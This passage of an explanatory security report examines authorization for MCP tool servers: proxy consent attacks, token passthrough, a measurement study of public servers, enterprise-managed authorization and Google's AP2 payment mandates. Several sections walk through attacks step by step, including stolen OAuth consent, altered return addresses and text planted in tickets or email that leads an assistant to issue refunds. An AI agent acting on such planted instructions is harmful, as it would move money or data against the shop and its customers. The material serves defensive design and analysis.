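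The 611 observations each cover one combination of server and requirement, and the other 286 combinations are unknown. An observation can record full support, partial support or none, so 611 isn't a count of requirements met. Brennenstuhl describes the project as an early preview with partial data, and 39 well-known services may not be typical of the many small servers that individual developers publish.

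Even so, the data can help client developers predict which connections will fail, as connections to Azure DevOps did. It includes whether a server publishes its metadata, whether its refusal includes the metadata's location, and whether its authorization server accepts the new client descriptions and hashed PKCE. Every observation has a date and a source, so others can check it.

Much of the data comes from a scanner that covered 36 of the 39 servers. It reads only public metadata and never signs in, so it can record that a server names an authorization server, but it can't test whether the server rejects a token meant for another service or lets one user pay another user's draft. Testing that would require accounts and valid tokens on each service, and probably the operators' permission. A refund server could meet every requirement the scanner checks and still allow call A.

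## MCP proxy servers: consent given to one client and used by another

Many tool servers hold no data and only give agents access to another company's service. Suppose the shop's refund server passes each refund to an outside payment company. The payment company has its own authorization server, where the shop's employees sign in and approve access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls a tool server like this a proxy. Many clients can connect to the proxy, but it connects to the payment company as a single OAuth client with one fixed identifier, say `refund-proxy`.

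A simpler design would have each client sign in directly with the payment company, but the company would then have to deal with clients it had never encountered. OAuth has a method for this called Dynamic Client Registration. The client sends the authorization server its name and a return address (the web address that should receive the authorization code after sign-in) and immediately gets an identifier, without anyone having to approve the registration.

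*When MCP Meets OAuth*, by the security vendor Obsidian Security, reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers Obsidian tested (4%) supported automatic client registration. Obsidian explains that open registration attracts spam and phishing, and that companies are reluctant to change a working sign-in system. Tool server developers therefore register once with the service by hand, and let MCP clients register automatically with the tool server.

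The client signs in with the refund server, which acts as an authorization server. Partway through, the refund server sends the employee's browser to the payment company for a second sign-in. Each sign-in produces its own authorization code and access token.

### How one approval serves two clients

The guidance lists four conditions that together make an attack possible.

| Condition | What it contributes |
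|---|---|
| The proxy uses one fixed identifier upstream | The payment company can't tell the refund server's clients apart |
| The proxy lets clients register automatically | An attacker can add a client with a return address of their choice |
| The upstream authorization server stores a cookie after the first approval | The payment company doesn't ask the employee again |
| The proxy doesn't obtain consent for each client before sending the user upstream | The refund server doesn't ask either |

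On Monday, the employee connects a desktop assistant to the refund server. The payment company asks whether `refund-proxy` may issue refunds, the employee approves, and the payment company stores a cookie in the browser to record the approval.

On Thursday, an attacker registers a new client with the refund server, with a return address on the attacker's website, and sends the employee a link that starts a sign-in for that client. When the employee clicks it, the browser sends the payment company the same identifier and Monday's cookie. The payment company skips its consent page and returns a code to the refund server. The refund server then completes its own sign-in by sending a second code to the new client's return address. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token and can now use the refund tools as the employee.

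The employee gave Monday's approval to the desktop assistant, but the two servers together applied it to every client of the refund server. Like Hardy's compiler, the proxy used valid authority on behalf of someone who lacked it.

MCP's usual sign-in protections don't prevent this. PKCE ensures that only the client that started a sign-in can redeem the code, but here the attacker's client started it. The token's audience is also correct, because the attacker uses the token at the refund server that issued it.

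The attacker can call the refund tool from an ordinary program, so they don't need to deceive a model by planting text in a ticket. Checks in the employee's client, such as Claude Code's classifier or CaMeL's labels, never run because that client doesn't make the calls. A policy gateway would also miss these calls unless the refund server accepted connections only from the gateway. The refund server's own limits would still apply. If it compared each refund with the order record, the attacker couldn't send money to a stranger, but they could refund real orders at the shop's expense and read any customer data the tools returned.

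### Consent for each client

The proxy can prevent this by keeping a list of the clients each user has approved and checking it before sending the user upstream. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page, which must name the client, list the upstream permissions it wants and show its return address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this consent for proxies that use a fixed identifier upstream and let clients register automatically. With this check, the employee would have seen a request from an unfamiliar client on Thursday and could have refused it.

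Only the proxy, here the refund server, can apply this remedy. The payment company receives the identifier `refund-proxy` both times, so it can't tell that the client has changed. It could ignore its cookie and ask for approval at every sign-in, but its page would name the refund server, which the employee already trusts. The employee's desktop assistant has no part in the second sign-in. The refund server has the new client's details and can stop the sign-in before the browser reaches the payment company.

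A consent page protects users only if the person who approves it is also the one who finishes the sign-in. Obsidian found that in the MCP server of Square, a payment company, an attacker could approve the consent page in their own browser and then get a victim to complete the sign-in. To prevent this, the guidance requires the proxy to store a random value in the browser once the user has approved, and to check for that value when the browser returns from the upstream service. The proxy must not store the value any earlier, because an attacker could then skip the consent page.

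Obsidian reported flaws of this general kind to several companies in July and August 2025, and says the companies had fixed them by late September. Square's first fix restricted the return addresses that new clients could register, but the attack still worked for clients that had registered earlier. A company that repairs its proxy should also review its old registrations.

The remedy depends on the user reading the consent page, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users connect new clients far less often than they approve commands, so fatigue should be less of a problem here. But the client supplies the name on the page, and an attacker could register a client called "Claude". The return address is better evidence because the authorization code will go there.

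Some operators don't leave this to the user. Obsidian describes servers that accept only certain return addresses at registration, such as those on the user's own computer, links that open a known application, or websites the operator has approved. This seems to protect a refund server better, although a new web-based client would have to wait for the operator's approval.

### Forwarding the client's token

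A proxy can ask for consent correctly and still mishandle tokens. Some proxies accept a token that the upstream service issued and forward it unchanged, instead of using a separate token upstream. The guidance calls this banned practice "token passthrough".

This is a separate error because consent determines which clients can obtain a token, while forwarding affects which token each later call carries. Asking the employee about every new client wouldn't stop the refund server from forwarding tokens, and using separate tokens wouldn't have prevented Thursday's attack.

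Forwarding a token can leave a request without a proper check, because the refund server doesn't establish that the token was meant for it, and the payment company may assume that the refund server already checked. Developers are tempted to forward tokens because they then don't have to issue or store a second set.

Obsidian found a tool server, which it doesn't name, that had no consent step and forwarded tokens. An attacker who obtained a user's token there could bypass the server and call the company's underlying service.

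Forwarding also makes audit records less reliable:

| Record | With separate tokens | With a forwarded token |
|---|---|---|
| Refund server's log | The employee, the client and the refund | The refund, but perhaps not the client, because the server may be unable to read the token |
| Payment company's log | A refund requested by `refund-proxy` | A refund that may appear to come from some other program |

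Suppose an auditor wants to know which program requested a $90 refund. With separate tokens, the auditor can trace the request to the refund server in the payment company's log, then to the client in the refund server's log. Both logs are needed because the payment company never had the client's name. With a forwarded token, the payment company's log may show the wrong program, and the refund server's log may not contain enough information to correct the error. If the shop later discovered that one client was malicious, it could have trouble working out which refunds to reverse.

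### How the May 2026 study found its servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws like these in public servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index machines on the internet, for text typical of MCP traffic and found 28,715 candidates. A script sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

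| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who can reach one of the 40.55% of servers in the first row can call its tools. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of these open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

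*Exposed by Design* (2026), a later study, confirmed 640 servers in July and found that 91.8% of the 414 it tested lacked OAuth. The closest figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with a fixed key. The later study found its servers through eleven sources, including software registries, so its sample was different and the higher figure doesn't show that security got worse. Within three days, 41.6% of its confirmed servers had disappeared, so any such count goes out of date quickly.

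### What the 119 tests found

Zhou and colleagues tested sign-in only on servers that advertised automatic registration, because registering with each service by hand would have taken too long. That left 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication and 7 that didn't complete a normal sign-in. They couldn't test another 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls.

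Of the remaining 119 servers, 81 (68%) also acted as OAuth clients of another service, like the refund server. The researchers connected to the 119 servers using Copilot in the VS Code editor, recorded the sign-in traffic and altered some requests to see whether the servers would accept them. They used only their own accounts.

The researchers' software raised 379 alerts, 325 of which they confirmed by hand as flaws. Every server had at least one flaw. The table groups the study's nine types of flaw by the party that should have made the missing check.

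| Party | What it failed to check or ensure | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server, at registration | That a new client's return address is acceptable | 114 (95.8%) |
| Authorization server, during sign-in | That the client has registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Authorization server, during sign-in | That the return address matches the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Authorization server, during sign-in | That the client uses the secure form of PKCE | 81 (68.1%) |
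| Authorization server, on its consent page | That the user can see the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Authorization server, when exchanging a code | That nobody has used the code before | 6 (5.0%) |
| Proxy, when sending the user upstream | That its own request uses PKCE | 12 (10.1%) |
| Proxy, when the user comes back | That nobody has altered the return address | 7 (5.9%) |
| Client | That the reply belongs to a sign-in it started | 3 (2.5%) |

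These counts add up to 335, ten more than the study's total, so the total is best treated as approximate. A proxy like the refund server is also the authorization server that the client deals with, so one developer may be responsible for most of the items in the table.

The finding that every server had a flaw depends heavily on the first row. Automatic registration accepts any return address unless the operator adds a restriction, and Zhou and colleagues urge that MCP require such restrictions. An attacker who registers a malicious address still has to get a user through the sign-in. Even excluding that flaw, 102 of the servers (85.7%) had a problem with PKCE or the consent page. At least 67 servers must appear in both the first and fifth rows, meaning they would register any return address and then fail to show it to the user.

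Ordinary OAuth services have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it. MCP developers seem to have inherited many of their mistakes from OAuth, and automatic registration makes those mistakes easier to exploit.

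The study doesn't report how many servers were vulnerable to Thursday's attack. All 119 advertised automatic registration and 81 relied on another service, but Zhou and colleagues didn't count how many of those services remembered a user's consent, or how many proxies failed to ask the user to approve each client. The closest result is the row about consent pages, which covers pages that don't show an address rather than servers that have no consent page. Obsidian's cases show that the attack worked on production servers, but not how common it was.

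### A return address changed along the way

One of the study's cases is a proxy that let agents manage database projects. The proxy sent users to an upstream service to sign in. It kept track of which client to return them to by putting the client's return address in a value that travelled through the user's browser to the upstream service and back.

The proxy didn't check whether anyone had changed the value, so an attacker could replace the address with their own and send the altered link to a user. The user would sign in on the upstream service's real page, and the proxy would then send the resulting code to the attacker, who could take over the account.

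The upstream service couldn't have detected this, because it returns the value without interpreting it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the proxy keep the return address on its own machine and send only a random reference through the browser. An attacker could not then substitute a new address by changing the reference.

The researchers reported their confirmed findings to the companies responsible and obtained nine CVE numbers (public identifiers for security flaws). Seven were for servers that let new clients register any return address. Another was for a server that didn't check the return address at sign-in or require PKCE. The ninth was for the open customer database, which wasn't one of the 119 servers.

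### How far the results apply

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study and 1.5% of all the live ones. They are also unusual because each offered automatic registration and let an outsider complete the sign-in. A server that accepts only clients its operator has registered by hand can't have the most common flaw. The 316 servers behind company access controls may be better protected, and the search engines may miss servers on private networks. The 95.8% figure is therefore a reason to be wary of open registration, but it isn't an estimate for MCP servers in general.

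A new study would also need a different way to identify servers that support only the July 2026 revision, which removed the opening handshake that the script used. Model Context Protocol now requires servers to answer a request for their supported versions and capabilities, and a new script could use that request instead.

### Whether the replacement removes the flaws

In July 2026, two months after the study, the MCP maintainers deprecated automatic registration in favor of Client ID Metadata Documents, the published files whose web addresses serve as client identifiers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), they can remove automatic registration no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

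Until then, both methods are available. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should first use any details arranged with the server in advance, then a metadata file, and automatic registration only as a fallback. Honest clients should gradually move to metadata files, but an attacker can still use automatic registration wherever a server offers it. Supporting metadata files therefore does little for a server's security until its operator disables or restricts automatic registration.

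The replacement does make impersonation harder, since an attacker can't add their own website to a well-known client's file. A made-up identifier should also fail, because the authorization server won't find a matching file.

However, attackers can publish metadata files too. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, expect some servers to accept any client that has such a file. Parecki and Smith (2026), in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, the current draft of the underlying standard, warn that a malicious client can put another client's name or logo in its file. They recommend that the consent page show the hostname from the client's identifier. An employee who sees a request from "Claude" at an unfamiliar website might then refuse it. A server could also accept only clients from websites it trusts, which would protect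 employees who don't read the page.

Applications on the user's own computer remain a problem because they usually receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address that refers to the same machine. A malicious program on that machine could use a real client's identifier and wait for the code at that client's local address. The consent page would show the correct name and website, and the file would match. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that the risk is the same as with automatic registration. MCP recommends an extra warning for clients that have only local return addresses, but this includes many legitimate desktop clients, so users may learn to ignore the warning.

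Most of the other flaws the study found don't depend on how a client registers. The authorization server still has to require PKCE, compare return addresses, show them to the user and reject used codes. The proxy still has to protect its upstream sign-in. A developer who skipped these checks under the old registration method could still skip them under the new one.

The same is probably true of Thursday's attack. The guidance lists automatic registration as one of the four conditions and notes that the attack still applies to proxies that support it. But a proxy that accepted any client with a metadata file would seem to have the same weakness. An attacker could publish a file listing their own return address, and the payment company would still receive `refund-proxy` and Monday's cookie. MCP's consent rule mentions only automatically registered clients, which seems too narrow.

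Parecki and Smith's draft has a broader rule that an authorization server may reuse an earlier authorization decision only for the same client and resource. A refund server that followed this rule would have to ask the employee to consent to the attacker's client. The rule wouldn't help if only the payment company followed it, because its client is always `refund-proxy`.

The replacement could help more by making some proxies unnecessary. If the payment company accepted metadata files itself, it could distinguish the desktop assistant from the attacker's client and ask the user about each one by name. Obsidian expects more companies to build MCP into their own services for this reason, but only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported the files. Independent developers will also keep running tool servers for services they don't control. If such a server uses one identity upstream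 for all its users, it will still have to record which clients each user has approved.

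## Enterprise-Managed Authorization: the employer's identity provider decides

With a consent page, the employee decides which clients may use the shop's tools, although the shop bears the cost of a bad refund. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, lets the employer decide instead. An administrator sets the policy in the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work applications.

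Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains that when employees authorize each server themselves, a new employee may have to approve dozens of servers one at a time, and when someone leaves, the company has to withdraw access from each service separately. Security staff can't apply a consistent policy because every connection depends on what an individual approved. Employees who choose the account on a consent page can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

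### From sign-in to refund

When an employee signs in to a client through the identity provider, the client receives an ID token, a signed statement of who the employee is. The client can't show this token to a tool server, because the token's audience is the client.

Token exchange, an OAuth standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way around this. A client gives an authorization server one token and asks for another kind in return. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF draft, specifies how to use token exchange here. The client trades the ID token for a signed assertion, called an ID-JAG, that only one other authorization server should accept.

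Suppose an outside software company runs the refund server for the shop. The exchange would go like this:

1. The employee signs in to the support assistant through the shop's identity provider, and the client receives an ID token.
2. The client sends the ID token back to the provider and requests an assertion for the refund server's authorization server. The request can also name the refund server and the scope `refunds:write`.
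3. The provider checks that the ID token is valid and belongs to this client. It then applies the administrator's policy, which determines whether this client may act for this employee at that server with those scopes. The provider can refuse or grant fewer scopes.
4. The client sends the assertion to the refund server's authorization server and authenticates itself. The authorization server checks the assertion's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and that it names the same client. If everything is in order, it issues an access token.
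5. The client calls the refund tool with the access token, and the refund server checks the token as it would any other.

The employee uses a browser only in step 1 and never sees a consent page for the refund server. The main contents of the assertion might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://auth.refunds.example",
  "client_id": "support-assistant",
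  "resource": "https://refunds.example/mcp",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "iat": 1796000000,
  "exp": 1796000300
}
```

The first four lines identify the provider, the employee, the authorization server and the client. The last two give the times of issue and expiry, which are 300 seconds apart here, as in the draft's example of a provider's response.

Parecki and colleagues have the tool server's own authorization server issue the access token, rather than the identity provider. This adds a step but lets the tool server's operator keep control over access. The operator can still reject an assertion from the identity provider, or grant only some of the scopes in it.

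Anthropic also requires a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer, and that authorization server must reject an assertion from any other provider, even if the signature is valid. Without such a list, the server could accept someone as an employee of the shop based on an assertion from another customer's provider.

Because the client identifier is fixed, the authorization server must recognize the client before the first assertion arrives. Anthropic therefore doesn't allow automatic registration with this method. Step 4 also requires the client to keep a credential secret. A program on an employee's own computer often can't do that, and Parecki and colleagues recommend that such programs use the ordinary consent page instead.

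### Who makes each decision

| Decision | With consent by each employee | With the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Which clients may reach the refund server | The employee, on the consent page | The administrator, through the provider's policy |
| Which account the client uses | The employee | The authorization server, from the identity in the assertion |
| Which scopes the client receives | The employee approves a request, which the authorization server may narrow | The provider applies the policy, and the authorization server may narrow the result |
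| Whether a particular refund goes ahead | The client and the refund server | The client and the refund server |

The employee loses the most here, but the tool server's developer also loses a way to ask which account or workspace the user wants. WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) points out that many developers used the consent page for this. The authorization server now has to work out the answer from the assertion, and if it matches people incorrectly, an existing user could end up with a second, empty account. WorkOS sells a product that handles these assertions, but anyone who writes their own matching code does face this problem.

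The provider has good information about the employee, including their groups, their role and how they signed in. The request also identifies the client, the authorization server and the requested scopes. The provider doesn't receive the task, the tool call, its arguments or the customer's ticket. After step 3 it has no part in the exchange, because the client sends its calls straight to the refund server. The provider's records would look the same whether the assistant issued one refund or two hundred.

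The IETF draft lets a client use Rich Authorization Requests to attach a structured description of the access it wants, which can be more detailed than a scope. The provider can accept, change or remove each part. In principle, the client could request a new assertion for every refund and include the order number and the amount. But those values would come from the model's proposed call, and the provider couldn't check them because it would have neither the order record nor the conversation.

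The provider's policy can also require a recent or stronger sign-in before the provider issues an assertion for refunds. The client then has to send the employee back to the provider. This would establish that the employee was at the keyboard, which is useful against an agent running unattended, but it wouldn't show the employee what the agent was about to pay.

### How quickly access ends

The best security argument for the extension is that it gives a company central control over departing employees' access. When someone is dismissed, the administrator disables one account, and the identity provider refuses all further requests for assertions for that account. Under individual consent, the company has to find every service the person connected.

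This revocation takes effect immediately for new assertions, but not necessarily for access tokens that the client already has, although Model Context Protocol describes it as immediate across all clients. The tool server normally accepts a token until it expires, without checking with the provider whether the employee still works there.

With the draft's example values, a client could keep its access for up to a day and five minutes after an administrator disables the account. An assertion lasts 300 seconds, and the access token the client exchanges it for lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. The gap is longest when the client receives the assertion just before the administrator disables the account and exchanges it just before it expires. With a one-hour access token, the gap would be at most an hour and five minutes.

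Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* recommends the extension partly because companies can shorten token lifetimes without making employees sign in again, so a former employee's access expires quickly. When an access token expires, the client gets a new assertion from the identity provider and exchanges it for a new token in the background. The provider applies its policy each time, so if an employee moves from the support desk to marketing, their access also changes at the next renewal.

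However, the client needs a way to renew access without involving the employee. According to Anthropic, Claude obtains a long-lived refresh token from the provider at sign-in and uses it to request assertions. The connection then lasts as long as that refresh token, possibly well after the employee has stopped work. A thief could do more with this token than with an ordinary access token, since it could be used to request assertions for every server the administrator has approved. The provider ties it to the client, so the thief would also need the client's credentials.

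### Connected before anyone asks

Removing the consent pages clearly adds convenience. An engineer at Ramp, a finance software company, says in Anthropic's announcement that 2,000 employees now find their tools connected when they first log in. The security chief of Supabase, a database company, says that teams previously had to give out personal access tokens or make people owners of the whole organization. With the extension, access follows each person's existing permissions, according to *Enterprise-managed auth for the Supabase MCP server* (Kilic and gregnr, 2026). This looks safer than handing out personal tokens, although testimonials from a product launch are better evidence of convenience than of security.

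The Agentic AI Foundation adds that users who face constant consent requests approve them blindly. That is probably right, and an employee who approves twenty servers on their first morning is unlikely to examine each one. But the extension removes only requests to connect, not any prompts the client shows before individual tool calls.

Connecting everything in advance also adds risk. With individual consent, an employee who never uses the refund tool never connects it, so text planted in an email can't make their assistant issue a refund. With the extension, the assistant may be able to reach the refund server from the first day because the employee belongs to a group that has access. Administrators tend to grant access by group, and a group's permissions have to cover whatever any of its members might need.

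Planted text could even trigger the connection. When a server refuses a tool call for lack of a token, Claude normally shows the user a card asking them to connect. With the extension, Anthropic says, Claude performs the exchange silently and retries the call. An employee who had asked only for a summary of their email would not see the card, which could have warned them that the agent was trying to reach the refund server. The client could still ask for approval of the refund itself, and a company that adopts the extension has more reason to turn that prompt on.

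A client could instead use the silent exchange to reduce authority, by discarding its refund token after each task and fetching another when the employee next asked for a refund. The employee wouldn't have to return to a consent page. The client would have to base the token request on what the employee typed, not on the model's proposed call.

### Gaps in the record

The Model Context Protocol is meant to give administrators one audit trail across every connector. This is an improvement for a company that doesn't know which clients its staff have connected. But the trail records only access decisions, so an auditor investigating a $90 refund would still need the refund server's log.

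The trail also leaves out connections that don't go through the provider. According to Anthropic, employees can still add personal connectors alongside the managed ones. A server that requires no authentication, like many of those Zhou and colleagues found, accepts calls without a token, so the exchange never starts. An administrator would have to block such servers by other means, such as network rules.

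In *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, Rebholz recommends that every company turn the feature on as soon as it can, but warns that companies could think it solves the whole problem. Rebholz writes for a security vendor, but the warning is fair, because an administrator who sees a list of approved servers might assume that somebody is also checking what agents do with them.

### Relying on one provider

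An attacker who took over the identity provider could issue assertions for any employee at every server that trusts it. Much of this danger exists without the extension, because the attacker could already sign in to the company's applications as those employees. The extension does make misuse easier to automate, because a program can collect access tokens from many services without opening a browser.

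If the identity provider goes down, clients can keep using their access tokens but can't renew them. A company with one-hour tokens would lose its agents' access within about an hour, while a company with one-day tokens might not notice. Short token lifetimes make revocation faster, but they also make the company more dependent on its provider.

The extension doesn't help people who have no employer to set a policy, and Model Context Protocol's guidance is that individual consent suits consumer applications better. The IETF draft also covers businesses that run a sign-in service for their customers, but some organization still has to operate the identity provider and set the policy. A freelancer who connects an assistant to five clients' systems would have to depend on each client's administrators or go back to consent pages.

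### Support in late 2026

*Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the design to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project in June 2025. Aaron Parecki works at Okta, which sells an identity provider. The project announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable, and the specification is now in the folder for stable extensions in the project's ext-auth repository.

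The underlying IETF document is less settled. It is still a working draft, and the revision of 21 May 2026 was due to expire on 22 November unless a newer one replaced it. A client can include a token identifying an agent that acts for the user, but the draft doesn't define how the provider should check it. A provider's policy can therefore name the support assistant as an application, but has no standard way yet to treat two agents inside that application differently.

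Anthropic added the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. According to WorkOS, it became generally available in Claude on 24 August 2026, and VS Code has offered a preview since June. Okta was the first supported identity provider, and in August it was still the only one Claude supported. An earlier copy of Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, which volunteers maintain, marked only Archestra.AI as supporting the extension and missed Claude and VS Code.

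Seven tool servers supported the extension at launch: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Datadog, Notion and Slack had joined them by late August, bringing the total to ten. Anthropic said in July that Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers, so ten is about 1% of that number. But some of the ten are widely used, and a company that relies on those could benefit now.

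Adoption is slow partly because the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server are separate products that must all work together. A Model Context Protocol charter for a group working on this method acknowledges that the exchange is valuable only when they do. A gateway can meet part of this requirement by performing the exchange for the servers behind it, as the open-source agentgateway does in a configuration the Agentic AI Foundation describes. WorkOS expects developers to maintain ordinary sign-in as well for some time, because many customers' identity providers can't issue the assertions yet.

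### The refund server under the shop's policy

Suppose the shop adopts the extension and allows only the support team to use `refunds:write`, and only through the support assistant.

| Attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| A marketing employee's assistant proposes a refund | The provider refuses the assertion, so the client gets no token |
| A former employee's client proposes a refund | The call fails once the existing token expires and the provider refuses a new assertion |
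| A support employee tries an unapproved client | The provider refuses the assertion |
| Call A: $90 to a stranger | The policy allows it; the refund server can stop it with the order record |
| Call B: $90 to the customer | The policy allows it; the refund server can't be sure whether the employee chose to pay compensation |

The provider is the best place to stop the first three attempts because it has current information about who works where. An attacker who registered their own client with the refund server couldn't get an assertion for it either. But if the refund server still offered ordinary sign-in to the shop's staff, the attacker could use that and exploit an earlier approval. Anthropic lets an administrator require that a connector use only the identity provider, but this is a setting in Claude and wouldn't apply to an attacker's client, so the software company would have to turn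 off ordinary sign-in for the shop's accounts.

The administrator approved the employee, the client, the server and the scope used in calls A and B. The shop could reduce the damage by granting the `refunds:compensation` scope only to supervisors. Call B would then fail for most of the support team, provided the refund server checked each amount against the order record. It would still succeed if a supervisor's assistant read the planted ticket, because the policy allows supervisors to pay compensation, whether or not this supervisor decided to make this payment.

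## Agent Payments Protocol: the user's decision travels with the request

An identity provider can confirm to a refund server that an employee may use a client, but not what the employee asked that client to do. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, provides that information for purchases. The user approves a purchase, or sets limits on one, and software turns the approval into a signed record called a mandate. The agent sends the mandate with its request, and the merchant and the payment provider each check it independently.

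The current version of AP2 is 0.2, from April 2026. That month Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the move as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing payment specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework that Mastercard developed with Google. The eventual standard may therefore differ from version 0.2.

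### Who signs and who checks

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company can play several of them.

| Role | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the order and drafts the mandates | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the user and gets them signed | That the user consents |
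| Merchant | Signs the order, called a checkout | That the mandate covers these items |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a payment token for the purchase | That the mandate covers this payment |
| Merchant's payment processor | Takes the payment | That the payment token belongs to this checkout |

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The other roles may use one, but they must verify mandates in deterministic code.

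The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how much the user will pay and to whom. Either mandate can be closed, applying to one specific order, or open, setting limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The merchant's signed checkout and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment method |
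| Open | Acceptable items and quantities, allowed merchants, the agent's public key | Limits on amount, payee, payment method, dates and repeat payments; the agent's public key |

The hash ties the two closed mandates to one order. If anyone changes the checkout, its hash changes and the mandates no longer match.

### Buying a $199 pair of shoes

The documentation's example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. With the user present, the purchase goes like this:

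1. The agent finds the shoes, and the merchant signs a checkout for one pair at $199.
2. The agent gets a list of the user's cards from the credential provider and selects one.
3. The agent drafts two closed mandates, and the trusted surface shows the user the shoes and the price.
4. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
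6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its own checkout.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the $199. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

The key in step 4 can belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, gave the user in advance. In the second, the company signs with its own key after asking the user. The second is simpler to set up, but the merchant must trust that the company really asked the user and kept the key away from the model.

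AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, because the user sees and approves the final order either way. Mandates matter more when the user is not present to approve the order.

Suppose the user wants the shoes for no more than $200 and doesn't want to wait for the agent to find them. The trusted surface shows the user two open mandates and signs them. Simplified, the one for payment would contain:

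```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD",
     "min": 0, "max": 20000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Demo Merchant"]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open Checkout Mandate"}
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
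}
```

The amounts are in cents, and the mandate expires after an hour. When the merchant offers the shoes at $199, the agent drafts the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and sends each one with its matching open mandate. The credential provider compares the $199 with the $200 limit, and the merchant compares the shoes with the list of acceptable items. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's key.

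| What the agent tries | With the user present | With the user absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payment to $249 | The credential provider refuses: the altered mandate no longer matches its signature | The credential provider refuses: $249 is over the limit |
| Switch to different shoes | The merchant refuses: the hash doesn't match the new checkout | The merchant refuses: the shoes aren't on the list |
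| Pay a different seller | The credential provider refuses: the altered mandate no longer matches its signature | The credential provider refuses: the seller isn't on the list |

Only the merchant checks the item at the time of purchase, and the merchant profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant could accept an order for shoes that the user hadn't listed, and the credential provider wouldn't notice because it doesn't receive the list. In a dispute, an adjudicator could find the mismatch by comparing the signed checkout with the user's open mandate.

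The rule against buying twice is weaker. An agent could try to use the same open mandate for two $199 orders. The specification forbids this, but that rule applies to the agent's own software. Credential providers may reject the second order, but the specification doesn't require them to. They must keep a running total only if the user has set an overall budget for repeat payments. A sensible credential provider would still track every open mandate.

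### What the receiving server gains

An access token might show that an agent is allowed to make payments from the user's account, while the mandate shows that the user approved up to $200 for one merchant and one order. The credential provider can verify this without seeing the conversation or trusting the agent. An outside server can't get the same assurance from CaMeL's labels, because they depend on an honest client.

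The mandates and receipts also provide evidence after the sale, although the specification does not set how long each party must keep them. Card companies want similar information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was developing a way for the parties to a payment to find out what a consumer had authorized an agent to do.

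AP2 has no mandate for refunds, but its documentation allows others to define new types. The shop could define one that names the order, the amount and the account. The refund server could then distinguish an employee who chose a $90 refund from one whose assistant copied the $90 figure from the ticket, because only the first would have signed for $90. The second employee's assistant could still draft a $90 mandate and ask for a signature, and the employee would then have to notice the wrong amount on the trusted surface.

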